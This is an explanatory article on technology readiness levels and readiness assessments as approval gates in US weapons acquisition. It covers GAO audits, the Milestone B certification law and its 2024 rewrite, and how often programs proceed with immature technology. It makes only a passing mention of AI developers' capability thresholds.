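# Technology Readiness Levels and Readiness Assessments as Gates, in Weapons Programs and in Frontier AI

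## How technology readiness is scored and used as a gate

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a score from 1 to 9 for how far a technology has been proven in tests and in use. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported a basic principle. At level 9, a finished system has worked in real missions. NASA, the US space agency, invented the scale, and the US Department of Defense uses it to help decide when a weapon program may move from trying out new technology to engineering a product. In a technology readiness assessment, experts identify the new technologies that the weapon depends on and score each one. If any score is below the required level, the program should wait, change its design or obtain a formal exception. Some AI developers have since published similar rules that call for stronger protections or a halt when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability.

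The Department of Defense plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programs, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

### Where the scale came from

Stanley Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first version of the technology readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. That year, Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen set out the levels in a conference paper on NASA's technology program. They were concerned with how far a technology must develop before researchers can hand it over to its users.

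NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. A NASA chart with a 1993 record number already lists all nine and defines level 6 by a test in a "simulated" environment. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, gave each level a short description, an example and a rough indication of cost. At level 6 he wrote "relevant" where the chart has "simulated", and he held that if space is the only relevant environment, the prototype has to be tested there. His example was a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets, because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works.

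The scale came into weapons buying through a 1999 GAO audit, which reported that maturing a technology before building it into a product was perhaps the most important factor in the product's success. GAO recommended wider use of the levels. The military endorsed them two years later, according to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023).

### The nine levels

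The table condenses the Department of Defense's hardware definitions and the evidence that supports each score, both from GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of parts on a laboratory bench that can show the parts work together.

| Level | What people have shown | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle holds | Published research |
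| 2 | The principle has a possible use, still speculative | Analytic studies of the application |
| 3 | Separate critical parts behave as predicted | Laboratory measurements set against predictions |
| 4 | Basic components work together on a breadboard in a laboratory | Bench results, with an estimate of how the breadboard differs from the intended system |
| 5 | A more faithful breadboard, with realistic supporting parts, works in a relevant environment | Results from simulated operating conditions |
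| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system works in an operational environment | Tests in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space |
| 8 | The actual system, in its final form, works under expected conditions | Developmental tests across the expected range of conditions |
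| 9 | The actual system succeeds in real missions | Operational test and evaluation reports |

Much of the scoring depends on two terms in the table. A relevant environment reproduces the most important and most stressful conditions of real use. An operational environment is real use, or at least conditions that cover all of the final system's requirements, including the ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries it. GAO warns that organizations and disciplines often define these terms differently, so two careful teams can score the same test differently.

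### From level 5 to level 7

Suppose a navy wants a ship radar with a new kind of transmitter module that gets more power out of a smaller antenna. To reach level 5, engineers connect a few modules to realistic power and cooling equipment and run them under simulated conditions. They record how these conditions differ from those at sea, how the results compare with what they expected, and what went wrong.

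To move the radar to level 6, its developers need a different test article, a prototype close to the intended radar in performance, weight and volume. They have to run it under the main stresses it would face on a ship: heat, salt air, vibration and false echoes from waves. A coastal test site might be enough. The assessors will want to know who ran the tests, how the site differs from a ship, and which problems remain unsolved.

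To reach level 7, a prototype of the radar at or near the planned design has to work at sea on a ship, drawing the ship's own power, with other transmitters running close by. Even an excellent result from the bench assembly would not get the radar to level 6, let alone level 7, because the score also depends on what the engineers tested and where. Mankins notes that a level 6 demonstration has to succeed before it earns the score, and GAO asks for enough repetitions, with consistent results, to reach statistical significance.

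The levels differ in cost. Mankins estimated that level 5 probably costs several times as much as level 4. A level 6 test costs a fraction of level 7 if done on the ground, but nearly as much if it has to be done in space. Level 7 costs a significant fraction of level 8, which is typically the most expensive. He wrote that the purpose of levels 6 and 7 is less to learn something new than to give managers confidence. Not every NASA technology had gone through level 7, and he thought it was normally worth doing only when the technology was critical to the mission and fairly risky. People disagree about where to put the gate mainly because a higher threshold provides better evidence, but the program has to pay for that evidence before anyone has approved full development.

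A score also applies only to a particular use of a technology. NASA gives the example of the Space Shuttle's fuel cells, which were at level 9. A major upgrade would have started at level 1, while the original design stayed at level 9. Mankins was less strict and would have started the upgrade at whatever level suited it. On either view, the radar's record at sea would not automatically carry over to a fighter aircraft, where the vibration, cooling and available space are different.

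### Scoring software

Software has no weight or volume to measure, and a program that runs well on a developer's machine may fail on the network where it has to work. The Department of Defense therefore has a parallel set of definitions for software. The early NASA charts already included a separate software scale that the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had proposed.

The radar software that turns echoes into tracks would reach level 5 when a prototype handled realistic problems on a processor like the intended one, with simulated connections to the ship's other systems. At level 6 it would have to handle the full-scale problem while partly integrated with existing equipment, and the engineers would measure properties such as throughput and reliability. At level 7 it would track real aircraft through the ship's actual combat system. Besides temperature and vibration, GAO counts the operating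 system, the communication protocols, the format and rate of the data, and the methods an attacker might use as part of the "environment".

The Department of Defense's guidance is less clear than it should be about how much of the software must exist at level 7. The Department's definition requires a prototype in which the functions that carry the critical technical risk are ready to demonstrate. But its *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), since superseded, described level 7 as having all source code written and tested, both in separate modules and as part of the whole. A program could therefore meet the definition with much of its code still unwritten or untested.

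Assessors can often judge software embedded in hardware by watching the hardware work. Standalone software is harder to assess, and GAO described the practice of assessing it as still evolving. Teams that build in short, repeated cycles may never hold a conventional design review or produce the paperwork that usually comes from one. GAO's experts recommended putting a software engineer on the assessment team and deciding beforehand what evidence will count.

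### The five steps of an assessment

GAO worked on its guide from 2013 to 2019 and drew on more than 180 experts. The guide divides an assessment into five steps, most of which are meant to keep the scores unbiased.

A readiness assessment starts with a written plan and a team. The plan sets the purpose, the definitions, the standard of evidence and how to handle dissent. GAO recommends three to five specialists from outside the program, with signed statements of independence. If the field is too small for outsiders to be available, a separate board can review the team's work. In practice, the team's independence is limited because the program manager usually recruits its members. Under the 2009 procedure, the manager also paid for the assessment, proposed the first list of technologies and supplied the evidence, although a senior science official in the military service nominated the experts.

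Next the team decides which technologies to score. Most of a warship's thousands of components are ordinary, and the assessment covers only critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. In 2009 the Department of Defense widened its definition to include anything that poses a major technological risk during detailed design or demonstration. People had been arguing over whether a given problem was "technology" or merely "engineering", and problems classed as engineering could go unscored.

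GAO's method starts from a breakdown of the whole system into its parts, and the team asks two sets of questions about each part. The technical questions are whether the technology is new or modified, and whether it must perform beyond anything it has demonstrated or work in an environment it was not designed for. The other questions are about consequences, such as whether the technology directly affects something the system must do, or whether a poor understanding of it could upset the cost or schedule. A technology becomes a candidate if the answer to at least one question in each set is yes. The team then confirms or changes the list of candidates and records its reasons, including why it left any technologies out.

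An overlong list of critical technologies draws money and attention away from those that need the most work. Leaving out a critical technology is worse, because nobody then scores it, and this often happens when the technology is familiar. GAO found that the US Army had failed to identify all of the critical technologies in the Crusader, a mobile howitzer it was developing in the 1990s and early 2000s, partly because the Army had long experience with some of them.

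In the third step, the team scores each technology. It agrees with the program manager on what would prove a given level, interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks that the test article and test conditions were good enough. The evidence may support a score at once, or the team may ask for more. Occasionally the team cannot give a score because the prototype was too crude or the results were inconclusive. Very large programs may sort a hundred critical technologies into groups of ten or twelve, and each group takes the score of its lowest-scoring technology.

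The fourth step is the report, which ties each score to particular test documents. Managers check the facts and reply in writing. If they disagree with a score, they attach their objection and the evidence for it.

Finally, officials use the findings at a decision point. GAO says that an assessment is not a pass/fail exercise and does not judge the people running the program. But the official making the decision needs to know whether the technologies have reached the required level, and managers know that their budgets and schedules depend on the answer. GAO had heard anecdotal reports of managers influencing scores for these reasons. Some of the evidence may also be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. Experts told GAO that a score stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes, but the Department of Defense noted in 2009 that assessments of its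 largest programs typically take a year or more.

### Plans for technology that falls short

When a technology misses the required level, the program can switch to a more mature alternative, ask the users to relax the requirement, or keep developing the technology. If it keeps developing the technology, it should write a technology maturation plan. The plan records the current and target scores, the tests that would justify a higher score, who will run them, how long the work will take, and how much it will cost. It should also name a backup technology and the points at which the program will switch to it. GAO expects managers to revise the plan as results come in. GAO considers it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then proceed as if it will mature on schedule by itself.

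None of the four critical technologies for the P-8A, a US Navy patrol aircraft, was mature when the aircraft entered development in 2004, but the program had a mature backup for each. Officials said the aircraft could still meet its minimum requirements with the backups. By 2008, the program had dropped one of the original technologies in favor of backups and added a new one. The contract had still grown by $1.2 billion, and GAO thought it impossible to know how the original four technologies would have turned out.

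A maturation plan addresses how hard the remaining work will be, which the readiness score does not measure. The score only records what engineers have demonstrated so far. Going from level 3 to 4 may take far less work than going from 6 to 7, and one technology at level 5 may be a few months from level 6 while another is many years away. Some programs separately estimate the advancement degree of difficulty, which covers the activities needed to reach the next level, their cost and duration, and the likelihood that they will fail.

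### Milestone B

A major US weapon program passes through three formal decisions, Milestones A, B and C, before it reaches the troops. Before Milestone A, planners compare possible solutions. Between A and B, the program develops its technologies, builds prototypes and tries to reduce the main risks. Milestone B lets it enter engineering and manufacturing development, in which contractors design the weapon in detail, integrate its parts and work out how to produce it. Milestone C allows production in small numbers, and by then the Department of Defense expected technologies to be at level 7 or higher. Programs on the rapid "middle tier" acquisition pathway, which is for prototyping or fielding within about five years, do not go through Milestone B.

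The decision authority is the official who grants or refuses approval. On the biggest programs, this was for many years a senior official in the Secretary of Defense's office. For those that reached Milestone A after October 2016, it is normally the acquisition chief of the military service that runs the program. More control is now moving to "portfolio acquisition executives". The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 promises them the power to direct programs, move money and adjust what a system does. Federal law requires the decision authority to certify before Milestone B that the technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6.

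Milestone B counts as the official start of an acquisition program because that is when the government starts paying to develop an entire weapon. Before then, it pays for studies, tests and prototypes, and it can drop one of them without losing the rest. The 2009 rules therefore barred awarding a development contract for a design with immature technology. They also required assessors to examine each competing bidder's proposal separately, since a generic review would not show which technologies the winning design used.

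The same technical problem also costs more to fix after the decision. If the radar's new transmitter modules run hotter than expected while it is a prototype at a coastal test site, engineers fit a larger cooler and repeat the test. Once detailed design is under way, a larger cooler affects the rest of the ship because it needs more electricity and room and adds weight high up. Other teams have already drawn the mast, the power supply and the compartments below using the old figures. They must redo that work, suppliers must change parts they may have begun to make, and everyone waiting for the radar still has to be paid. GAO cautions that a program with technologies below level 7 at its preliminary design review, an early checkpoint in development, lacks a solid technical basis for its design.

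For that reason GAO recommends level 7 at the start of development, one level above the legal requirement, except where testing in real conditions would be impractical, chiefly in space. Most major NASA projects in recent years have reported reaching level 6 by their preliminary design review. The Department of Energy, which builds plants to treat nuclear waste, also used level 6 when it approved a project's baseline, and told GAO that it planned to recommend level 7 for projects above $750 million and for first-of-a-kind engineering. The case for level 7 is strongest where the whole difficulty lies in the difference between a good simulation and real use. It is weaker where the operational test would need something close to the finished weapon, because the program would have to spend much of its development money before development was approved.

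### A worked example

Take an invented program with five critical technologies, scored 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5. It is approaching Milestone B.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every technology must reach 6 | One falls short (the 5) | Not ready |
| Every technology must reach 7 | Three fall short (both 6s and the 5) | Not ready |
| The average must reach 6 (a mistake) | (7 + 7 + 6 + 6 + 5) ÷ 5 = 6.2 | Seems ready |

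Under the first rule, the program only has to address its weakest technology, either by building a prototype and testing it successfully in a relevant environment or by substituting a technology that has already passed such a test. Under the second, it needs three maturation plans and three demonstrations in real operating conditions, which could take years longer. Under the average, it passes and enters full development with a part that exists only as an assembly on a bench.

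The average is wrong because the scale is ordinal. Its numbers only rank the levels, just as places in a race rank the runners without showing the time between them. Averaging them treats the steps between levels as equal, but nobody has shown that the distance from 5 to 6 equals the distance from 6 to 7. Suppose NASA had kept 6 and 7 but called the present level 5 "3", and fitted the four lower levels beneath it. The order and every test result would be the same, but the average would now be (7 + 7 + 6 + 6 + 3) ÷ 5 = 5.8, and the program would fail.

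The rule that every technology must reach level 6 does not have this defect. For any renumbering *f* that keeps the levels in order, the lowest new score is at or above *f*(6) exactly when the lowest old score is at or above 6, so the verdict does not depend on which numbers label the levels.

A median is legitimate on an ordinal scale, but the median of the five scores is 6, which would also let the program through. A typical score is the wrong test because a critical technology is by definition one the system needs. If the radar's transmitter fails, two excellent technologies elsewhere on the ship do not make up for it. Scores of 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2 also average 6.2, and in that program two essential parts would be little more than ideas on paper.

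Even the correct rule applies to each technology separately, so it doesn't show whether the five will work together. Engineers have tried to fill this gap with separate scores for integration and for whole systems. The result also depends on which technologies the assessors list as critical. If they decide that the technology at level 5 is not critical after all, the remaining scores are 7, 7, 6 and 6, and the program meets the level 6 standard without another test.

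## How US law made mature technology a condition, then loosened it

From January 2006 to December 2024, federal law required the decision authority to certify before Milestone B that a program's technology had reached level 6, or to waive the rule and explain why to Congress. Congress has since rewritten the section so that the decision authority must confirm that the decision considered the technology's maturity. It is debatable whether an immature technology still blocks approval. The case for such a rule goes back to an audit GAO finished in 1999.

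### GAO's comparison of 23 technologies

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) compared 23 technologies that engineers had put, or tried to put, into new products. Three came from the carmaker Ford and one from the satellite maker Hughes. The other 19 came from five weapon programs, some that had run into trouble with new technology and some that had not. GAO asked the managers of each technology to score its readiness at the time it joined the product. The scores ranged from level 2 to level 9. Four of the products had been in development long enough to show results.

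| Product | Scores at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT, an Army anti-tank munition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

BAT was supposed to locate tanks from a great distance by their noise. When the program began, the sensor for this existed only in paper studies. The Army did not build a prototype sensor until more than six years later, after full engineering development had started.

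The Navy tested a new periscope at sea before requiring it for its Virginia-class submarines. A conventional periscope retracts through every deck and largely determines where the control room goes. The new one sent its images down a cable, so designers could arrange the submarine differently, but they would have had to redesign it drastically if the periscope had failed. The Navy tried the periscope on an existing submarine in 1992 and 1993, and made it a requirement for the new class only in 1995. By 1999 the submarine program was within 15 percent of its cost and schedule estimates, though it was still early in development.

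Four products are a small sample, and GAO had picked the companies because they were known for success. The managers also scored the technologies after learning which ones had caused trouble. GAO noted that the Army had changed the Comanche's scope, funding and pace for reasons unrelated to technology. A comparison of technologies within the Comanche program is more persuasive, because those changes affected the whole helicopter. The rotor and engine started at level 5 and added little to the overruns. The integrated avionics and the infrared night-vision sensor started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5.

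GAO also found that the military kept accepting immature technology largely because of how development was funded. The Department of Defense usually paid its laboratories to take a technology no further than level 5. In fiscal 1999 it set aside $3.5 billion for advanced technology development and $29.6 billion for developing particular weapons, so a technology often had to be part of a weapon program to get the funds to mature. In 1996 the Air Force started the Airborne Laser as a weapon program while its key technologies were immature, which won the support of users and the funding the Air Force wanted. Once a program was under way, a manager who asked for another year to fix a technology could lose the money planned for the next phase.

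### Level 6 or level 7

GAO's audit already recommended that technology reach level 7 by the start of development. Most of the companies GAO visited wanted the equivalent of level 8 before a technology could enter a product. They made an exception for space, where level 6 is the highest score a technology can earn without flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which already used the scale, accepted level 6 while a program was being defined. For engineering and manufacturing development it wanted level 7 and regarded anything lower as high risk. GAO argued that managers who start development with technology at level 7 can concentrate on fitting the parts together, while those who start with less mature technology have to finish inventing it at the same time. One acquisition official thought the two jobs were equally hard.

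The two troubled products in the audit, however, had scores of 5 and below, and the two successful ones had scores of 6 and above, so a rule set at level 6 would have sorted them just as well as one set at level 7. There are two reasons not to rely on this result. The only success at level 6 was a satellite, which is weak evidence about helicopters or ships. Weapon programs at the time also began a whole phase before engineering and manufacturing development, so a technology at level 6 on the first day still had time to reach level 7. But GAO had no group of weapons that entered engineering development at level 6 to compare with a group that entered at level 7, so it could not show how much the extra level helped.

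GAO also did not want the number applied without exception. People who had used the scale told its auditors that a lower score could be acceptable if the schedule and budget left enough time to mature the technology, but that they might insist on a higher one if the whole product depended on it.

The Department broadly agreed with the audit and accepted that managers should get technology to level 7 before putting it into a weapon. But elsewhere in its reply, it gave level 6 as an example of the high level that laboratories should help a technology reach before engineering development. GAO responded that the standard should be at least level 7, whoever was managing the work. The Department also said readiness was one of several considerations, along with the urgency of a threat and the cost of owning a weapon over its life, and GAO did not dispute this.

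The Department of Defense and GAO disagreed about whether program managers could refuse immature technology. The Department said they already could. GAO had found that fixed performance requirements often forced managers to accept a technology, and that the managers' methods for judging it often missed the risk. On the Comanche, for example, the Army's requirements could not be met without the advanced avionics and sensors.

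The Department did not adopt level 7 as a minimum. Its May 2003 policy, which GAO quotes in its status notes for the audit, required laboratories to demonstrate a technology in a relevant environment "or, preferably in an operational environment". A program could meet that standard at level 6. GAO nevertheless lists its level 7 recommendation as implemented.

Congress used the lower standard when it legislated in 2006, most likely because that was already the Department's minimum and a law requiring level 7 would have stopped programs that were following the policy. Cost also favored the lower standard, because the laboratories usually ran out of money at level 5. The first version of the law also covered satellites, for which level 7 would have required launching one before anyone had approved the program.

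### The certification and the independent review

Congress created the certification in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2006, part of a yearly series of laws that set defense policy. By then, the Army's huge Future Combat Systems program was already in development with immature technology. The rule is now section 4252 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which also records Congress's amendments to it.

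At first the decision authority certified the state of the technology without having to rely on anyone else's review. The decision authority could waive the requirement in order to meet critical national security objectives, but had to send the reasons to the defense committees in writing within 30 days. In 2008 Congress required the program manager to report any change that undermined the certification. The decision authority could then withdraw the certification or cancel the approval, so a program could in principle lose its place in development if a promising test result turned out to be wrong.

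Under this arrangement, an official who wanted a program to go ahead could also judge whether it was ready. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 addressed this weakness. The official still made the finding, but now had to base it on an independent review by the Department's research chief, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The act also removed a separate certification that the program had a "high likelihood of accomplishing its intended mission". An official could sign that in good faith about almost any program, whereas a claim that a prototype has worked under stated conditions can be checked against test records. Congress also required budget documents to carry a prominent notice for any program that had received a waiver, until the program met the requirements.

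In 2016 Congress replaced the research chief's review with an independent technical risk assessment, which now has its own section, 4272. The assessment must identify any critical technologies and manufacturing processes that have not been successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. Congress required one before Milestone A, to find the technologies that would need maturing, and others before Milestone B and before production.

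Section 4272 originally required the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the assessment was conducted. Since 2019, according to the U.S. Code, the Secretary has had to "conduct or approve" it, which allows another part of the Department to do the work. The section does not define "independent" or mention readiness levels. Its only threshold is demonstration in a relevant environment, so neither a technology at level 6 nor one at level 9 is listed as a problem.

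### Who does the scoring

Under the Department's 2009 guidance, an independent team of experts scored the critical technologies. The 2011 guidance gave that job to the program manager, with help from independent experts. The 2009 act still required the research chief to review the result independently.

The main argument for an independent team is that it has less to lose than the program manager by reporting a low score, which can delay the program. The manager may also know too little about the technologies. GAO found in 1999 that BAT's technologies had bypassed the Army's own science organizations, so the manager took them on with little information about their state. An outside team is also more likely to notice a technology that the program fails to list because it is so familiar.

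There is also a reasonable argument for having the program manager run the assessment. The manager knows the design, controls the test data and bears the consequences of a bad choice. Even under the 2009 procedure, the outside experts depended on the program for their evidence. When outsiders assess the technology shortly before the decision, the assessment can also become a test to pass, and its findings can come a year or two too late to help the manager choose between technologies.

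Moving the scoring to the manager makes sense if the manager can say no without being punished for it, and GAO had found that this was often not so. Ford's product managers were effective judges. They could reject any technology that fell short of standards they had agreed with the company's scientists, and the Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much. Ford's scientists had developed that system, and the Jaguar team lost nothing by refusing it. A manager in the Department who gives a low score, however, may put the program's own funding at risk. Where that pressure remains, the independent team is the safer choice, although it is slower.

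### What Congress changed in December 2024

Section 807 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 rewrote the Milestone B rule. The table sets out the main changes.

| Subject | Until December 2024 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of the section | "Certification required" | "Factors to be considered" |
| Technology | The official certifies a successful demonstration in a relevant environment, on the basis of the independent assessment | The official confirms that the decision considered this factor |
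| Exceptions | Waiver for critical national security objectives | No waiver procedure |
| Delegation | The official may not delegate the certification or the waiver | No ban |
| Budget documents | Prominent notice for programs with a waiver | No notice |
| Report to Congress | Summary report, with an item on the independent assessment | Written record of the decision within 15 days, with more on request |

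The amended section starts with three things that the decision authority "shall ensure". The first is that there is enough information to justify entering engineering and manufacturing development. The second is that the authority has made appropriate trade-offs among cost, schedule, feasibility and performance to make the program affordable, and that the civilian and military heads of the service agree with those trade-offs. The third is that there are sound plans for reaching production.

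The law then lists 15 factors. The first is a preliminary design review and the second is the demonstration of the technology in a relevant environment. Others concern affordability, cost estimates, funding, market research and maintenance. A program cannot receive Milestone B approval until the decision authority confirms that these factors were considered in the decision. The official must sign a written record of this confirmation and keep the supporting documents. Program managers must still report changes that affect the basis of the decision, and the official can still cancel the approval.

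Two less conspicuous changes may matter as much as the new heading. The old certification had to be based on the independent technical risk assessment, but the new technology factor does not mention that assessment. Section 4272 still requires the assessment before Milestone B, so the Department will have a list of any critical technologies that have not passed the test, but neither section now requires the decision authority to base the finding on that list.

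Congress also dropped the requirement for an assessment before Milestone A. That assessment identified technologies that needed work while the program was still comparing solutions and could change course cheaply. The first assessment the law now requires comes just before the program seeks approval to enter full development.

### Must the technology work, or need the official only consider it?

One could read the amended section as keeping the old condition. It states the technology factor as a fact, that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", and an official can hardly take a demonstration into account if none has taken place. The written record must also "confirm compliance" with the list of factors. One of those factors is that the program complies with the Department's own policies and regulations, and it would be odd for Congress to make that compliance a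 consideration rather than a requirement.

The text better supports the looser reading. Congress used "ensure" for the three general duties and "considered" for the factors, and it could have listed the demonstration with those duties if it had wanted to keep it compulsory. The policies and regulations mentioned in one of the factors bind a program whether or not this list repeats them. "Compliance" with the list can mean that the official considered everything on it.

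The missing waiver also favors the looser reading. If a demonstration were still compulsory, removing the only exception would have made the rule harsher, which would be strange for an amendment meant to make approval easier. If the official only has to consider the technology, there is nothing to waive and the notice in the budget documents has no purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) fits this interpretation. It describes the House and Senate bills as removing several approval requirements and substituting factors aimed at "streamlining" the process.

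The better reading is therefore that an official may approve a program with immature technology after considering the problem and signing the record. The duty to ensure that there is enough information to begin development still limits this discretion somewhat. Whether the information is sufficient is a judgment about the program as a whole, so one failed or missing test does not settle it, though a critic could argue that there is too little information when nobody has tested an essential part in realistic conditions.

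Before the amendment, the decision authority for the invented program with scores of 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5 could not truthfully certify its technology because of the 5. Unless the program first dealt with that technology, the official had to personally sign a waiver, justify it by critical national security objectives and explain it to Congress, and the budget documents would carry the notice.

The amendment made exceptions easier to grant and harder for outsiders to notice. Under the looser reading of the present law, the independent assessment still rates the technology at level 5. The official considers the assessment, approves the program and signs a record that all the factors were considered. Congress gets that record within 15 days, but the section does not require the record to identify the technology that fell short. The defense committees can ask for an explanation and the underlying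 documents, but they may not know about the shortfall.

### The argument about speed

Reformers argued that the approval process itself had become a cause of delay. According to its summary, *H.R. 8070* (2024), the House's version of the bill, was meant to focus Milestone B on each program's risks and to cut "redundant and unnecessary documentation burdens on Program Managers". The following year, a House Armed Services Committee report quoted in AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform* called the acquisition system "broken and too slow, rigid and bureaucratic to meet evolving threats".

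Delay also has drawbacks. In 1999 GAO expected the F-22 fighter to have almost 600 obsolete components by fiscal 2000, while it was still in development. The Department calculated at the time that a typical program passed through four program managers, seven Secretaries of Defense and 11 yearly budgets, any of which could change its direction. If managers wait for every technology to mature, a weapon may arrive after the threat has changed. A rule that treats all programs alike makes it hard for an official to accept a small technical risk to meet an urgent need.

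GAO replied that mature technology had helped companies develop products faster. Leading carmakers had cut their development cycle from seven years to two, and consumer electronics firms from two years to six months. The firms GAO visited said that finishing the technology before starting product development was a main reason. Industry experts estimated that solving a problem before product development saved ten times as much as solving it afterward. Officials in the Virginia-class program believed that knowing the state of the key technologies had helped shorten the program definition phase by about 75 percent compared with earlier programs.

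These figures leave out the years before product development begins. Ford worked on its voice controls for more than ten years before they appeared in a car, and Hughes spent more than ten years on its solar cells. GAO acknowledged that the companies' practices might not make technology mature faster. A soldier waiting for a weapon cares about the total time, so the company figures do not prove that a readiness gate gets weapons to the field sooner. They better support the claim that a gate shortens the expensive part, when a large engineering team is at work, and makes the delivery date easier to predict.

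But approving a program early does not make its technology mature faster either. The Comanche's avionics were still immature after a decade in the program. When immature technology is delaying a weapon, an earlier Milestone B starts full development sooner but may not produce a working weapon any sooner.

The complaint about paperwork is stronger, but Congress could have met it by shortening the list while keeping the technology demonstration as a firm condition. The law it passed relaxed the technology test more clearly than it reduced the paperwork. The official still had to confirm 15 factors, and a program that prepares documents showing that each one was considered may not save much work.

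The same act wrote the rapid "middle tier" pathway permanently into Title 10, as Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA* reported. Programs on this pathway, which Congress created in the fiscal 2016 act, skip Milestone B, so urgent projects could already avoid the old certification without any change to section 4252. Reformers therefore have to base their case for loosening the rule on the programs that remain on the ordinary route, which are often the largest and the hardest to correct later.

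### The 2025 strategy and the next defense bills

The Department's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 goes further toward leaving the decision to the people in charge of programs. It creates portfolio acquisition executives, and some of their powers are close to those GAO wanted managers to have in 1999. An executive who can relax a requirement can replace an immature technology with a proven one, which the Comanche's managers could not do. One who can move money can pay for another year of testing without endangering the whole program.

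The same powers could as easily help a program proceed with immature technology. An executive under pressure to deliver could use the money to start full development early and count on the technology to mature in time. Before the 2024 amendment, the decision authority would still have had to make the certification personally and base it on the independent assessment. The outcome now depends more on how the Department rewards its executives and whether it treats refusing a technology as good management or as delay.

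Congress made another, smaller change in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, removing the factor concerning the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the military body that reviews what new weapons need to do, and leaving 14 factors. The April 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2026) shows that the technology factor did not change.

The fiscal 2027 bills before the House and Senate in July 2026 proposed more modest reforms than the previous year's, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Field found lawmakers worried that the Department was not using the flexibility they had already given it. The Senate bill contained many reporting requirements and would restrict officials' travel until they met set objectives. The Senate committee's summary of the bill described measures to hold the Department accountable for carrying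 out the fiscal 2026 reforms.

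## How often immature technology gets through, and what it costs

Nearly half of the costly programs that entered the rapid acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. GAO counted 18 out of 40 in its July 2026 assessment, and seven of the 18 entered in the latest year it reviewed. Their technologies were at level 6 or lower, and some were at level 3 or 4, the laboratory stage.

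The pathway is meant to take about five years. Eight of the programs that began with immature technology are still on it, and seven of those eight still have immature technology. In its 2025 assessment, GAO looked at seven other programs that had left the pathway, none of which was ready for production or fielding when it left.

The Department of Defense plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 rapid programs in the 2026 assessment, and the Space Force accounts for nearly half of that. Fourteen of the 23 are expensive enough that they would count as major programs on the ordinary route.

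### Programs that named no critical technologies

Eleven programs that have started on the rapid pathway since 2018 named no critical technologies at the outset and had no plans to name any later. With no technologies to score, these programs cannot be counted as immature, so the true rate may be higher than 45 percent. If all 11 are among GAO's 40, only 29 programs had scores, and the rate among those is 18 out of 29, or 62 percent.

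The Army put the XM30, its planned replacement for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, on the rapid pathway in 2018 but did not identify the program's critical technologies until seven years later. Two of the 16, a high-voltage battery and a combined starter motor and generator, were immature. Around the same time, the program completed its critical design review, which checks that the detailed design is ready to build. The contractors were still making prototypes of the two immature technologies and expected to test them toward the end of fiscal 2026.

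Seven years somewhat overstates the delay. The Army committed no money to the XM30 until 2021, and the Department counts the five-year limit from then. So the list came about four years into the five years allowed, which is still very late to find out which parts need the most attention. Program officials told GAO that the XM30 was on track and that they had deliberately held off on Milestone B to keep their options open for speeding up production. If the Army chooses another route, the 16 technologies may never come before a Milestone B official.

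A program's list of critical technologies can also grow after the program is under way. The Army's Mid-Range Capability, which mounts Navy missiles and launch tubes on Army vehicles, identified three more critical technologies, all immature, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). The Space Development Agency, which buys large groups of military satellites, told GAO that it does no formal technology risk assessments for its data-relay satellites. Its contractors assess the risks informally. The agency launched the first 42 satellites of its current generation in September and October 2025, a year later than planned.

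GAO contrasts programs like these with the F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were all at level 7 or higher when it joined the part of the pathway meant for fielding weapons. The F-15EX reached full-rate production within five years. Four programs have started on that part of the pathway since 2018, and it is the only one that has moved fully into production.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the F-15EX would probably have arrived sooner under any set of rules. It is an updated version of a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, while the XM30 is a new vehicle. The F-15EX does show that a program can finish on the pathway's timetable if it starts with technology that works.

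### What the 45 percent measures

Rapid programs skip Milestone B, so the 45 percent doesn't measure how often immature technology gets past it. GAO also set a higher standard than the old certification did, counting a technology as mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites. A ground vehicle with every technology at level 6 would be immature by GAO's count but could have met the legal standard. But GAO adds that the rapid programs it reviewed generally start at around level 5 or lower, so many of the 18 would probably have failed the legal standard too.

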